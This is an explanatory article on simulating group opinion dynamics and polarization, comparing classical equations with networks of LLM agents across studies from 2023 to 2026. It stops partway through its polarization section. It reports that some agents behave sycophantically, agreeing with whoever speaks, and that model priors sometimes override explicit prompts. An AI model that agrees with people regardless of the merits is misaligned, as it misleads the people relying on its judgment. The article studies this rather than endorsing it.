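# Simulating Opinion Dynamics and Polarization with Networks of Language-Model Agents

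## How group opinion is modelled, with equations and with language models

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Researchers simulate a population, give each member a starting opinion and a rule for reacting to the others, and see where the opinions end up. For decades the rule was an equation. Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the equation with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each member of the population is then an LLM agent, a language model instructed to play one person. The agent has a memory and a persona, a short description that might include an age, job, party and starting opinion, and it reads and writes messages.

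Most people who build these simulations want to learn about human societies. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to propose LLM agents in place of equations, with the goal of forecasting polarization and targeting interventions better. A newer motive is that language models now talk to one another on social platforms of their own, as Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, so their collective behaviour matters whether or not it resembles that of people. The two aims need different evidence. If ten agents agree after a long exchange of messages, they may have persuaded one another, the underlying model may tend towards that answer whatever anybody writes, or the prompt may have nudged them into agreeing. Researchers studying models can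 report the agreement and then look for the cause, but those studying people must also show that a human group would have reached the same opinion for similar reasons.

### Four things a group can do

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) distinguishes three end states. In consensus, all members hold the same view, or nearly the same in practice. In polarization, opinions gather around two opposing poles. In fragmentation, more than two clusters persist. Others use these terms more loosely; Chuang and colleagues, for example, speak of fragmentation whenever opinions end up more spread out.

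Group polarization is the shift of a group, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. Despite its name, it is different from polarization. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) give a measurable version, in which all members start on the same side of a neutral point and the group's mean ends further from that point than it began.

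Each invented group below has four members with opinions from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favour), where 50 is neutral. Spread is the standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator.

| Before | After | Mean | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 65, 75, 85 | 78, 80, 80, 82 | 70 → 80 | 12.9 → 1.6 | group polarization and consensus |
| 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 → 50 | 12.9 → 0 | consensus only |
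| 35, 45, 55, 65 | 10, 15, 85, 90 | 50 → 50 | 12.9 → 43.4 | polarization |
| 35, 45, 55, 65 | 20, 50, 50, 80 | 50 → 50 | 12.9 → 24.5 | fragmentation |

The group that starts at 55 to 85 becomes both more extreme and more united. A researcher who looked only at its spread would call this depolarization. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, therefore use separate formulas for the two changes, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Homogenization is the spread before discussion minus the spread after it. Group polarization is the change in the mean, multiplied by +1 if the group started above 0.5 and by −1 if it started below. The 55-to-85 group scores about 0.11 on homogenization and 0.10 on group polarization.

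### What human groups do

Psychologists discovered group polarization while studying risk. In a 1961 master's thesis at MIT, James Stoner tested the common view that a committee is more cautious than its members. Sunstein (1999) reports the figures in *The Law of Group Polarization*. Graduate students of industrial management read twelve dilemmas. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students named the lowest chance of the company proving sound at which they would advise the move. Each group then agreed on a unanimous answer, and its members answered again in private. Twelve of the thirteen groups moved towards more risk. In the private answers, 39% moved towards risk, 16% moved towards caution, and 45% did not change.

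This "risky shift" was half of a wider pattern, as other dilemmas, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, reliably made groups more cautious. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* identifies the group's median position before discussion as the best predictor of the shift's direction, and uses this to explain why American groups shifted towards risk and Taiwanese groups towards caution. Groups that started from more extreme positions also shifted further.

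The same effect occurs in political discussion. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 citizens from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with people from their own city. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The working-paper version by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie also reports that disagreement within the groups fell while the division between the cities grew. Group polarization inside two separate groups can therefore polarize the population that contains them.

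Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. According to social comparison theory, people like to see themselves as holding the socially approved view a little more strongly than average. When discussion reveals that others already hold it as strongly, they move further in that direction. If so, seeing other people's positions should be enough to shift opinions without any argument. In experiments it does shift them, about half as much as discussion does. Sunstein cautions that this does not settle the matter, because people can also treat others' positions as information about what is right. According to persuasive arguments theory, people shift because of the arguments they hear. Members who lean one way know mostly arguments for that side, but each knows different ones, so discussion exposes everyone to more of them.

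The comparison and argument theories make the same prediction for a one-sided group. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that tested the theories against each other by dividing each group into opposing camps of similar size. Comparison should widen the gap between the camps, and an exchange of arguments should narrow it. The gap narrowed massively, and the usual group polarization also appeared but was much smaller. This favours the argument theory but hardly rules out comparison. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends arguments as a sufficient explanation, against critics who held that they only facilitate shifts that comparison motivates. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies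 that support a further cause, the mere repetition of one's own view.

Group polarization is well documented among like-minded people whom an experimenter leaves to argue, but much less certain in other settings. Gabbay and colleagues object that both theories predict a shift whenever everybody leans the same way, and leave out competing forces such as majority pressure. In their own experiment, groups of three discussed bets on American football games, and a significant risky shift appeared on only one side of the bet. Luskin and colleagues looked at 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, which are organised discussions among members of the public. They found no routine polarization, and if anything a faint movement towards the middle. Participants in these events receive materials covering competing claims, whereas those in the classic experiments supply all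 the arguments themselves. In the "wisdom of partisan crowds" effect, one-party groups become more accurate when members see one another's average estimate. A simulated group that fails to polarize may therefore still match some human experiments, though not others.

### The classical equations

In the simplest model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, every agent replaces its opinion at each step with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to. The update rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) is the list of all opinions at step t and W is a table of weights whose entry in row i and column j is the influence of agent j on agent i. Each row of W sums to 1. Under mild conditions, the group reaches consensus.

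Real disagreements often outlast discussion, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model accounts for this by tying agents to where they began:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1−γ)x(0)

The list x(0) holds the starting opinions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how susceptible agents are to influence. At γ = 1 the equation is the same as DeGroot's, and at γ = 0 opinions don't change. In more general versions, each agent has its own γ.

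Take two agents who start at 20 and 80, let each listen only to the other, and set γ = 0.5. The next opinion of the agent who began at 20 is half the other's current opinion plus 10, and for the agent who began at 80 it is half the other's current opinion plus 40. After one step both stand at 50. They do not stay there, since each still feels the pull of its starting point: the next values are 35 and 65, then 42.5 and 57.5, then 38.75 and 61.25. They settle at 40 and 60. The mean has stayed at 50 and the gap has shrunk from 60 to 20 without closing. (With γ = 1 these two would swap opinions for ever, which is the kind of case that the mild conditions exclude.)

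*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives a general formula for the final opinions, which can be used instead of running the steps. In the notation used here, it is x(∞) = (1−γ)(I − γW)⁻¹x(0), where I is the identity matrix. The formula holds when every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, and there is some attachment to starting opinions. For the pair above, each agent's final opinion is two thirds its own starting opinion plus one third the other's.

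Since every final opinion is an average of starting opinions, no agent can end up beyond the most extreme opinion in the initial group. The mean can still move if some agents are more stubborn than others. For example, if one agent starts at 60 with γ = 0.5 and another at 80 with γ = 0, the moderate agent moves to 70, the extreme one stays at 80, and the mean rises from 70 to 75. This is group polarization. It results from assuming that extremists are harder to move, which Gabbay and colleagues describe as the prevalent approach to extremism in models of this type.

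In bounded-confidence models, an agent ignores any opinion further from its own than a threshold r. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe the two standard versions. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, a random pair of agents meets at each step, and if their opinions lie within r of each other, both move some way closer. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, every agent averages all neighbouring opinions within r. For example, four Hegselmann–Krause agents might start at 10, 20, 80 and 90, with all of them neighbours and each including its own opinion in the average. With r = 20, they form two camps at 15 and 85 and stay there. With r = 60, all four reach 50 in three steps. The same starting opinions can therefore lead to polarization or consensus depending on r, which the researcher chooses.

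### A language model in place of the equation

An LLM simulation keeps the outer frame of these models, with its agents, starting opinions and repeated encounters, and replaces the update rule. One step in the design of Chuang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random. It puts the first agent's persona and memory into a prompt, along with the topic, and the language model writes a short message in that person's voice, in the form of a tweet.
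2. The program puts the second agent's persona and memory into another prompt, adds the tweet, and asks for a reaction. The model answers in ordinary prose.
3. A classifier, here a separate language model, reads the reaction and turns it into a whole number from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). That number is the second agent's new opinion.
4. The program updates both memories, with the tweet that one agent wrote and the other read, and the next step begins.

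At the end the researchers compute the final mean opinion, B, and the spread, D, which Chuang and colleagues call "bias" and "diversity".

Each part can be designed in different ways. Memory can be a growing list of everything that happened or a summary that the model keeps rewriting. The prompt can forbid agents to bring in outside information. Chuang and colleagues found that without this restriction, agents invented outside facts or contacts about 15% of the time, so an opinion might change because of someone who doesn't exist. In Cau and colleagues' design, agents accept, reject or ignore an argument, and the program moves their opinion one point closer, one point away, or not at all, so no classifier is needed. Because rejection pushes opinions apart, these agents can become more extreme than anyone was at the start (up to the ends of the scale), which none of the averaging models allows.

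The obvious advantage of LLM agents is that they can use language to give reasons for their opinions. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that agents in most older models pass on only the opinion itself. Such models cannot directly represent persuasive arguments theory, because they contain no arguments. LLM agents' personas can also include an occupation, a religion or a political history, which would be awkward to write as a number.

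With LLM agents, researchers no longer know the rule by which opinions change. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a researcher chooses γ and can prove where the group will settle. In an LLM agent, any corresponding quantity comes from the model's training. A researcher can prompt the agent to be stubborn but can't know beforehand how stubborn the prompt will make it. This also makes the two kinds of model hard to compare. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 agents with a Friedkin–Johnsen baseline on the same network, with immovable agents in both. For the other agents, the equation weights conviction and influence equally. The language model has no such setting, so a difference between the two runs may come from that choice of weight as well as from anything specific to language.

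Probine and colleagues tried to recover the rule from simulation results. They ran groups of 30 agents on three model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma3) and three topics (climate change, vaccines and gun control), turned the posts into numbers, and fitted the classical equations to them. Adding a term that pulls every agent towards one fixed opinion, specific to the model and the topic, cut the error in the predicted mean by up to 88%. Accounting for attachment to starting opinions or a preference for like-minded neighbours did little to improve the fit.

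If each of the two agents in the earlier example still gives half the weight to the other agent, but now gives a quarter to its own starting opinion and a quarter to a fixed opinion of 90, they settle at 65 and 75 instead of 40 and 60. An observer who saw only the opinions might attribute the 20-point rise in the mean to a persuasive argument. In the fitted equations, the weight on the fixed opinion ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while the weight on starting opinions never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. For several combinations of model and topic, an equation with no interaction between agents predicted best. Probine and colleagues caution that the fixed opinion may reflect the model prior, meaning the answer a model tends towards whatever the other agents say, but may also contain effects of the prompt or of the method that turned posts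 into numbers.

That last worry has some support. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose opinion is a number updated by a known formula, which pulls it towards both the incoming message and the starting opinion, much as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The agents still exchange opinions as text, and each model distorted them differently. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude amplified the negative ones. The stubbornness that the researchers had set could still be recovered from the conversations. This design lets researchers choose the update rule again, but the language model no longer determines how opinions change.

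## Why simulated groups agree on accurate answers

The first experiments of this kind already showed the pull towards a fixed opinion that Probine and colleagues fitted in 2026. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues started groups of agents with opinions across the whole scale and found that the agents tended to drift towards the truth. They attributed this to a bias in the language model, which appeared even when the agents did not talk to each other.

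### Ten agents and fifteen known answers

Each group had ten agents running on GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model that is now many generations old. Two agents started at each of the five opinions from −2 to +2, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The program then paired agents at random 100 times. All 15 topics had known answers. Five came from science, five from history and five from common sense, such as whether fire is hot. Agents discussed each topic as a claim made by a "Theory XYZ", which was true in some runs and false in others. For global warming, the true version claimed that it is real, and the false version claimed that it is a conspiracy by governments. A perfectly accurate group would end at +2 on a true claim and −2 on a false one.

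The table gives the final mean opinion (B) in runs without a confirmation-bias prompt, the instruction to favour information that supports one's own belief.

| Model and topics | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all 15 topics | −1.33 | +0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, science | −1.70 | +0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, history | −1.12 | +0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | −1.16 | +1.18 |
| GPT-4, science | −1.48 | +1.00 |
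| Vicuna-33B, all 15 topics | −0.38 | +0.58 |

(The three GPT-3.5 categories have five topics each, so their true-claim figures should average +0.52. They average +0.67, so one of the published numbers must be off, but the pattern is the same either way.)

The GPT-3.5 groups ended much closer together, with a spread of about 0.6, and on the correct side of neutral. But they rejected false claims (−1.33, nearly eight standard errors from zero) far more firmly than they endorsed true ones (+0.52, less than two standard errors from zero). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these agents come to deny false claims, but rather weak evidence that they come to accept true ones.

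Chuang and colleagues also tested groups that began unanimous about global warming. Ten agents who all strongly believed the conspiracy theory ended at −1.3, a near-complete reversal. Ten agents who all strongly denied that global warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2. Both groups began with the same view of the climate, and only the wording of the claim differed. Both also ended with a fairly negative opinion of "Theory XYZ", so a general suspicion of anything called a theory could explain these two results, even if the agents had no regard for truth. But suspicion alone can't explain why groups that began evenly divided on global warming reached exactly −2 on the false claim and +2 on the true one.

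Chuang and colleagues first ruled out their classifier as the reason groups moved further away from false claims than towards true ones. It matched the majority of human raters on 84% of a sample of responses and showed no systematic bias. They then guessed that developers train models harder to refute misinformation than to affirm what is true. The asymmetry disappears on common-sense topics, which fits this guess, since few people spread misinformation about the temperature of fire. Vicuna, an open model, fits it less well, because its groups leaned slightly further towards true claims than away from false ones. The asymmetry is best treated as a finding about two OpenAI models on contested science and history.

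Any agent in these groups could meet any other, so the experiment could not show whether a false belief would survive inside a cluster of like-minded agents. Probine and colleagues later used several kinds of random network, including some with separate communities, and still found the pull towards a fixed opinion. When they let every link have its own strength, their equations predicted new runs only slightly better or no better.

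### Agents who never talk

To check whether persuasion explains why agents' scattered opinions merge, Chuang and colleagues gave agents the same personas and starting beliefs but no messages, and asked each for its opinion ten times. The answers still tended to move towards the truth, which points to the language model's prior. Groups that started out unanimous support the same conclusion. If everyone starts at +2, averaging leaves everyone at +2, so the first doubts had to come from the model itself.

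The control shows that a group can drift without conversation, but Chuang and colleagues do not report how much conversation adds. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, measured drift with and without discussion. Their ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars, a question with no factual answer, and filled in a six-item questionnaire after each of 20 rounds. On a scale from −1 to +1, the spread of opinion began at 0.47. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 ended at 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without it, so discussion contributed nothing to their agreement. GPT-4.1 agents ended at 0.34 with discussion but moved apart to 0.60 without it, so discussion brought them together by more than the fall from 0.47 to 0.34 suggests.

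Discussion made no difference to the final spread of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents with mildly opinionated personas, but it made a large difference when the researchers gave them committed ones, such as a climate scientist who regards subsidies as a moral necessity. Every committed agent kept to its side when alone, but only 60% did with discussion. The agents that were alone also wrote no statements of their own, so some of the difference could come from writing statements rather than reading other agents' messages.

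Some of the drift happens before the agents have anything to react to. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had two agents discuss twelve statements and their negations, using six models. According to the journal version, pairs typically moved towards a point specific to the topic, mostly in the first round, and changed little afterwards. With Grok, however, the distance between the agents stayed roughly constant. Occasionally an agent failed to express its assigned opinion even at the start.

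### Changing where the group starts

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a test that does not need a silent control group. The researcher runs the same discussion many times from different starting means and looks at where the groups end. If agents only average one another's opinions, a group that starts ten points higher also ends ten points higher. If the model prior decides the outcome, every group ends in the same place. Yang's formula covers everything in between:

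final mean = (1 − κ)m0 + κp

Here m0 is the group's starting mean, p is the model prior, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the outcome that the prior determines. Suppose a model asked on its own rates its agreement with a false claim at 0 out of 100, so p = 0. With κ = 0.9, a group that starts at a mean of 50 ends at 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, and a group that starts at 80 ends at 8, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 3. With κ = 0, the groups would end at 50 and 80.

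The formula follows from the Friedkin–Johnsen equation with one more term, a pull of strength η towards the prior:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ − η)x(0) + ηp

If no agent has more total influence than any other, averaging alone does not change the group mean. The mean m then settles where m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m0 + ηp. Solving for m gives Yang's formula with κ = η/(1 − γ). Social influence can therefore amplify a prior. If η = 0.1 and agents ignore one another (γ = 0), the prior determines a tenth of the final mean. If γ rises to 0.8, the prior determines half, because each agent also averages in the opinions of others that the prior has already moved. Yang calls prior-driven agreement an "artifact", but agents may still be influencing one another while it forms.

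Yang applied the test to six claims. The table shows how far the final mean lay from the starting mean, averaged over the different starts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Safety of GM food | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
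| Vaccines are harmful | −28.3 | −26.6 | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −46.2 | −46.1 | −18.4 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, all four models averaged. On the two settled claims, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved a long way towards rejecting them, wherever the group began. Claude's shift on the flat Earth was about as large as the formula permits. The average starting mean was 48 and Claude's own answer was about 2, so the shift would be −46 if the prior fully determined the result. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, although its shift of −6.5 is too large to be chance. Gemini averaged on every claim, and a Gemini group that mostly believed in a flat Earth at the start still did at the end.

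The flat-Earth result may be an artefact of the scale, because the prior sits at the bottom and opinions near the end of a scale can move in only one direction. Yang therefore repeated the test on numerical facts whose answers lie well inside the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71), of the human body that is water (60), and of the air that is oxygen (21). Some groups started at 15 and others at 90. Qwen 3.7 Max groups converged on the right number from both sides for all three facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups did so for the Earth's surface and for oxygen, but stayed much closer to their starting points on the human body. Gemini groups mostly averaged again, as did DeepSeek groups on the two water questions, though not on oxygen. The end of the scale cannot explain these results, so the pull towards a known answer is real in some models and largely missing in others.

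Yang presents the results as a correction to Chuang and colleagues, who in Yang's view failed to distinguish averaging on debatable claims from prior-driven agreement on settled facts. That is a little unfair, since Chuang and colleagues studied only settled topics and listed this as a limitation. On such topics, Claude and GPT-5.5 behave much as GPT-3.5 did. Yang's more useful additions are that the pull toward accurate answers disappears when the question is debatable, and that Gemini hardly shows it.

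κ itself needs careful reading, because the formula assumes that agents stay tied to their starting opinions. In free-text discussions, Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents anchored almost entirely to their latest opinion and hardly at all to their first. Probine and colleagues, too, found very little weight on starting opinions. Without that tie, the group mean moves a fraction η of the remaining distance to the prior in every round, so even a weak prior wins eventually. With η = 0.1, the prior would determine 34% of the mean after 4 rounds and 88% after 20. A measured κ may therefore depend on how long the discussion ran as well as on the model.

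### When agents argue in sentences

In the tests so far, Yang's agents could respond to a number. Yang also ran discussions in which six agents wrote free text for four rounds, with different results. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents converged, with average remaining disagreements of 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents kept most of their disagreement, at 59 to 76 points.

Tests with a single neighbour would have suggested the opposite. When Yang showed an agent one neighbour's numerical opinion, DeepSeek moved the most, by 43% of any change in the neighbour's number, and Claude moved the least, by 15%. An impersonal number with no neighbour attached had nearly the same effect, so this is hardly social influence in the usual sense. A better predictor was how far an agent moved when a whole group argued with it in prose. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way towards the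 group, and the other three hardly moved. Across 16 models, this measure correlated at −0.70 with the disagreement left at the end of discussion. There were exceptions, notably Mixtral, which yielded to a group when tested alone but did not converge in discussion.

The layout of the network affected how fast agents converged but not which models converged. On a ring, where each agent hears only two neighbours, disagreement was still about 35 points for Claude and GPT-5.5 after four rounds, compared with 64 to 72 for the other models. Yang also looked for agents that move away from an opponent's view and found none, which matters more for polarization.

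### Four accounts of the update rule

Researchers disagree about how agents update their opinions. Probine and colleagues find that a fixed opinion, shared by all agents on a topic, explains most of the updating. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report behaviour largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) find that opinions move outside their initial range, which cannot happen under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) attribute agreement to agents accepting some opinions more readily than others.

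He and colleagues had five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. They chose a fictional person so that the models would have little prior view of him. The prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. In the Friedkin–Johnsen runs, the prompt also showed each agent its first opinion, but the fitted weight on first opinions was only 2% for Mistral Large, and the highest was 18%, for GPT-4o mini. The researchers also judged the fit on the same rounds they had used to estimate about 25 weights. The experiment therefore shows that language models can behave roughly like the equation when they are prompted to and the topic gives them no reason to do otherwise, but it is not much evidence that they do so by default.

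Pokharel and Dantu gave three agents, connected in a ring, a task with a right answer. The agents read a list of symptoms, assigned probabilities to possible diseases, and revised them over five rounds. In one group running on Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent had started. The probability of the correct diagnosis overshot the agents' initial range by more than 0.10 in 77% of the Llama runs, but in only 23% for Qwen3 and 27% for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that pulls on each agent and need not match its first answer. On runs they had left out of the fitting, the anchor explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed for Llama, against about 5% for the classical equations. It was no better than those equations for Qwen3 and much worse for gpt-oss.

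Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the anchor is an inference. Agents may instead have become more confident by combining their reasons, just as two doctors who are each 60% sure of a diagnosis for different reasons may both be 80% sure after comparing notes. Llama agents exchanged explanations as well as probabilities, and the experiments had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone. A strong pull also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Llama groups moved the most but were right least often, in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

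Cau, Pansanella and colleagues based their account on the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle with no right answer about whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. In an earlier version of the work, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), populations of 140 agents came to agree that the ship is the same when the prompt presented that statement, and that it is different when the prompt presented the opposite. A belief about ships cannot explain both results. Agents running on Mistral tended to accept opinions that favoured the statement and resist those that opposed it, so each encounter was more likely to move opinion toward the statement than away from it. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with whoever is speaking, would move opinion in both directions. Llama 3 agents came closer to sycophancy, since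 they accepted nearly everything, including strong disagreement. The earlier version named sycophancy as a main trait of the agents and the published one rejects that description, but the contrast between Mistral and Llama suggests that whether agents are sycophantic depends on the model.

Selective acceptance and a fixed opinion, or prior, can look identical in fitted equations because both move the mean steadily in one direction. But only a prior can move agents who are alone or unanimous, since selective acceptance requires somebody to voice the favoured opinion. Chuang and colleagues' groups moved in both situations, so a prior must be at work on settled facts, whether or not selective acceptance also contributes.

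Topic explains a good part of the conflict between these accounts, but not all of it. Agents averaged their opinions about a fictional man and debatable policies, and were pulled strongly towards one answer on diseases, vaccines and the shape of the Earth. But Probine and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 agents moved towards a strongly favourable opinion on gun control and hardly responded to their neighbours, while Yang's newer models averaged on nuclear power. The age of the models could account for this, as Probine and colleagues suggest, but so could the format, since their agents wrote posts and Yang's gave numbers. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) also found directional biases on a question without a factual answer. Its agents leaned towards consensus, caution and ethical concerns when deciding how much to fund an item.

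Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They ran six language models under one protocol and used a statistical criterion to select the best equation for each. On car subsidies, this was the Friedkin–Johnsen model for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a pull towards one shared opinion for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a pull towards the two extremes for Claude Sonnet 5. When the topic changed to a four-day working week, the best equation changed for Gemini and Sonnet, though the language models that had kept the most disagreement on subsidies mostly did so again. The choice of language model therefore affects the opinion dynamics even when the prompt and topic stay the same, and for some language models the topic affects them too.

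The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an equation for social influence, described the Claude Opus 5 discussions best in all five runs. This result can be misleading, because those agents ended just as close together when they had nobody to talk to.

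## When simulated groups polarize

Without intervention, most of the groups described so far lost much of their disagreement. To maintain or increase division, researchers have mostly either told agents to resist contrary information or controlled whom the agents hear from.

### Telling agents to be biased

Chuang and colleagues used a weak and a strong version of their confirmation-bias prompt. The weak version told agents they would be more likely to believe information that supports their beliefs and less likely to believe information that contradicts them. The strong version told them to believe only supporting information and dismiss everything else. The table gives results for the same ten-agent GPT-3.5 groups and 15 topics as before, with agents that remember every message.

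| Prompt | False claim: final mean (B) | False claim: spread (D) | True claim: final mean (B) | True claim: spread (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The stronger the confirmation-bias prompt, the larger the final spread of opinions. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation and point out that equation-based models behave the same way when confirmation bias increases. But this compares the biased groups with groups that had no such prompt. The biased groups' opinions were hardly more spread out at the end than at the start. Every group began with a spread of 1.49, and a group split evenly between −2 and +2 would score 2.11. On true claims, the strong prompt left the mean at −0.10 and the spread at 1.52, almost exactly where they began. The simplest explanation is that most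 agents kept their original opinions, though some could have swapped opinions without changing the mean or the spread.

On false claims, even the strong prompt did not preserve all the disagreement. The spread fell to 1.24, and the mean dropped by 0.90 towards rejecting the claim. The prompt told these agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their views, so the model prior seems to have overridden an explicit instruction.

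The strongest evidence of actual divergence comes from agents whose memory was a summary that the model kept rewriting. With the strong prompt and true claims, the spread of their opinions reached 1.65, four standard errors above its starting value. This change is small, because if one of the four mildly opinionated agents in a group had become strongly opinionated, the spread would have risen to 1.60, and if two had, it would have risen to 1.70.

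Yang tested more directly whether the confirmation-bias prompt drives groups apart or only keeps them apart. Agents belonged to two linked communities, one starting with low opinion scores and the other with high ones. By default, the gap between the communities shrank to 38–55% of its original size. With the prompt, it grew slightly in all five models, to 102–109% of the original.

For two linked communities to move apart, their members would have to react to opponents by moving away from them. Yang expresses this as a growth factor, by which the gap is multiplied in each round:

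g = 1 + 2γβc

Here γ is how strongly an agent responds to a neighbour, and c is the share of its links that lead to the other community. β is negative if the agent moves closer to an opponent, zero if it ignores the opponent, and positive if it moves away. With γ = 0.2 and c = 0.25, the gap shrinks by 10% a round at β = −1 and grows by 10% at β = +1. Yang confronted strongly opinionated agents with a hostile neighbour and found no model with a positive β. Yang concludes that societies of these models cannot polarize unless somebody induces it.

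*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) reports that after reading a message from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases for DeepSeek, 31% for GPT-4.1-mini and 40% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this movement may have little to do with opponents, because agents also became more extreme in 18 to 23% of cases after a message from a more moderate ally.

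The two findings are compatible because Yang measured the average response, which can shift towards the opponent even when many individual responses shift away. In a smaller test, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave agents a polite post in favour of remote work, which the agents opposed. About half of the agents (53%) moved towards the sender, and the average shift was 0.23 on a scale from −1 to +1. When the researchers added one sentence dismissing anybody who disagreed, only 27% moved towards the sender, but the average shift was still slightly positive, at 0.06. Yang's result may therefore depend on how civil the messages are.

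### Choosing who talks to whom

A population can also polarize without anyone moving away from an opponent. If agents with mild opinions hear mainly from more extreme agents on their own side, ordinary averaging will pull each side outwards. Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, built this into an early experiment with 100 agents, spread evenly over five stances from −2 to +2. In each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others and then stated its own again. For an agent with a positive stance s, the chance of meeting an agent with stance s′ depended on the weight

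1 / (1 + e^(−α(s′ − s)))

with a mirror-image rule for negative stances. At α = 1, an agent at +1 gives a weight of 0.73 to a partner at +2, 0.27 to a neutral one and only 0.05 to one at −2.

With α = 1, GPT-4 agents debating in English split into two extreme camps on whether AI should have human rights and on whether master's graduates should go on to a doctorate. With α = 0.5, they still split on the doctorate but all converged on absolute refusal of AI rights. GPT-3.5 groups mostly converged, and always did in Japanese. Ohagi's regressions show that an agent's new stance depended on both its old stance and the average stance of the agents whose opinions it had read, so averaging is enough to explain the split. The experiment therefore shows that interacting with certain agents can draw these agents to extremes, but the researcher determined which agents interacted. Ohagi also gave the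 more extreme stances more emotional reasons, which may have made extreme agents more persuasive.

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their own contacts in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. Their main simulations had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents, and one had 2,000. The topics were American party allegiance, gun control and a ban on abortion. At the start, 40% of agents were neutral, 20% were mildly on each side and 10% were firmly on each side. Each agent's only persona was someone who cares about the issue, and each began with about four contacts.

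In every round, the program shows an agent a contact's opinion and reasons and asks whether the agent would enjoy continuing to share thoughts with that contact. If the agent says no, it gets a random new contact. It then writes a short message to persuade the contact, reads the messages from all its contacts, and picks one of five opinions. The agents have no instruction to prefer people who agree with them, although asking about enjoyment somewhat encourages this.

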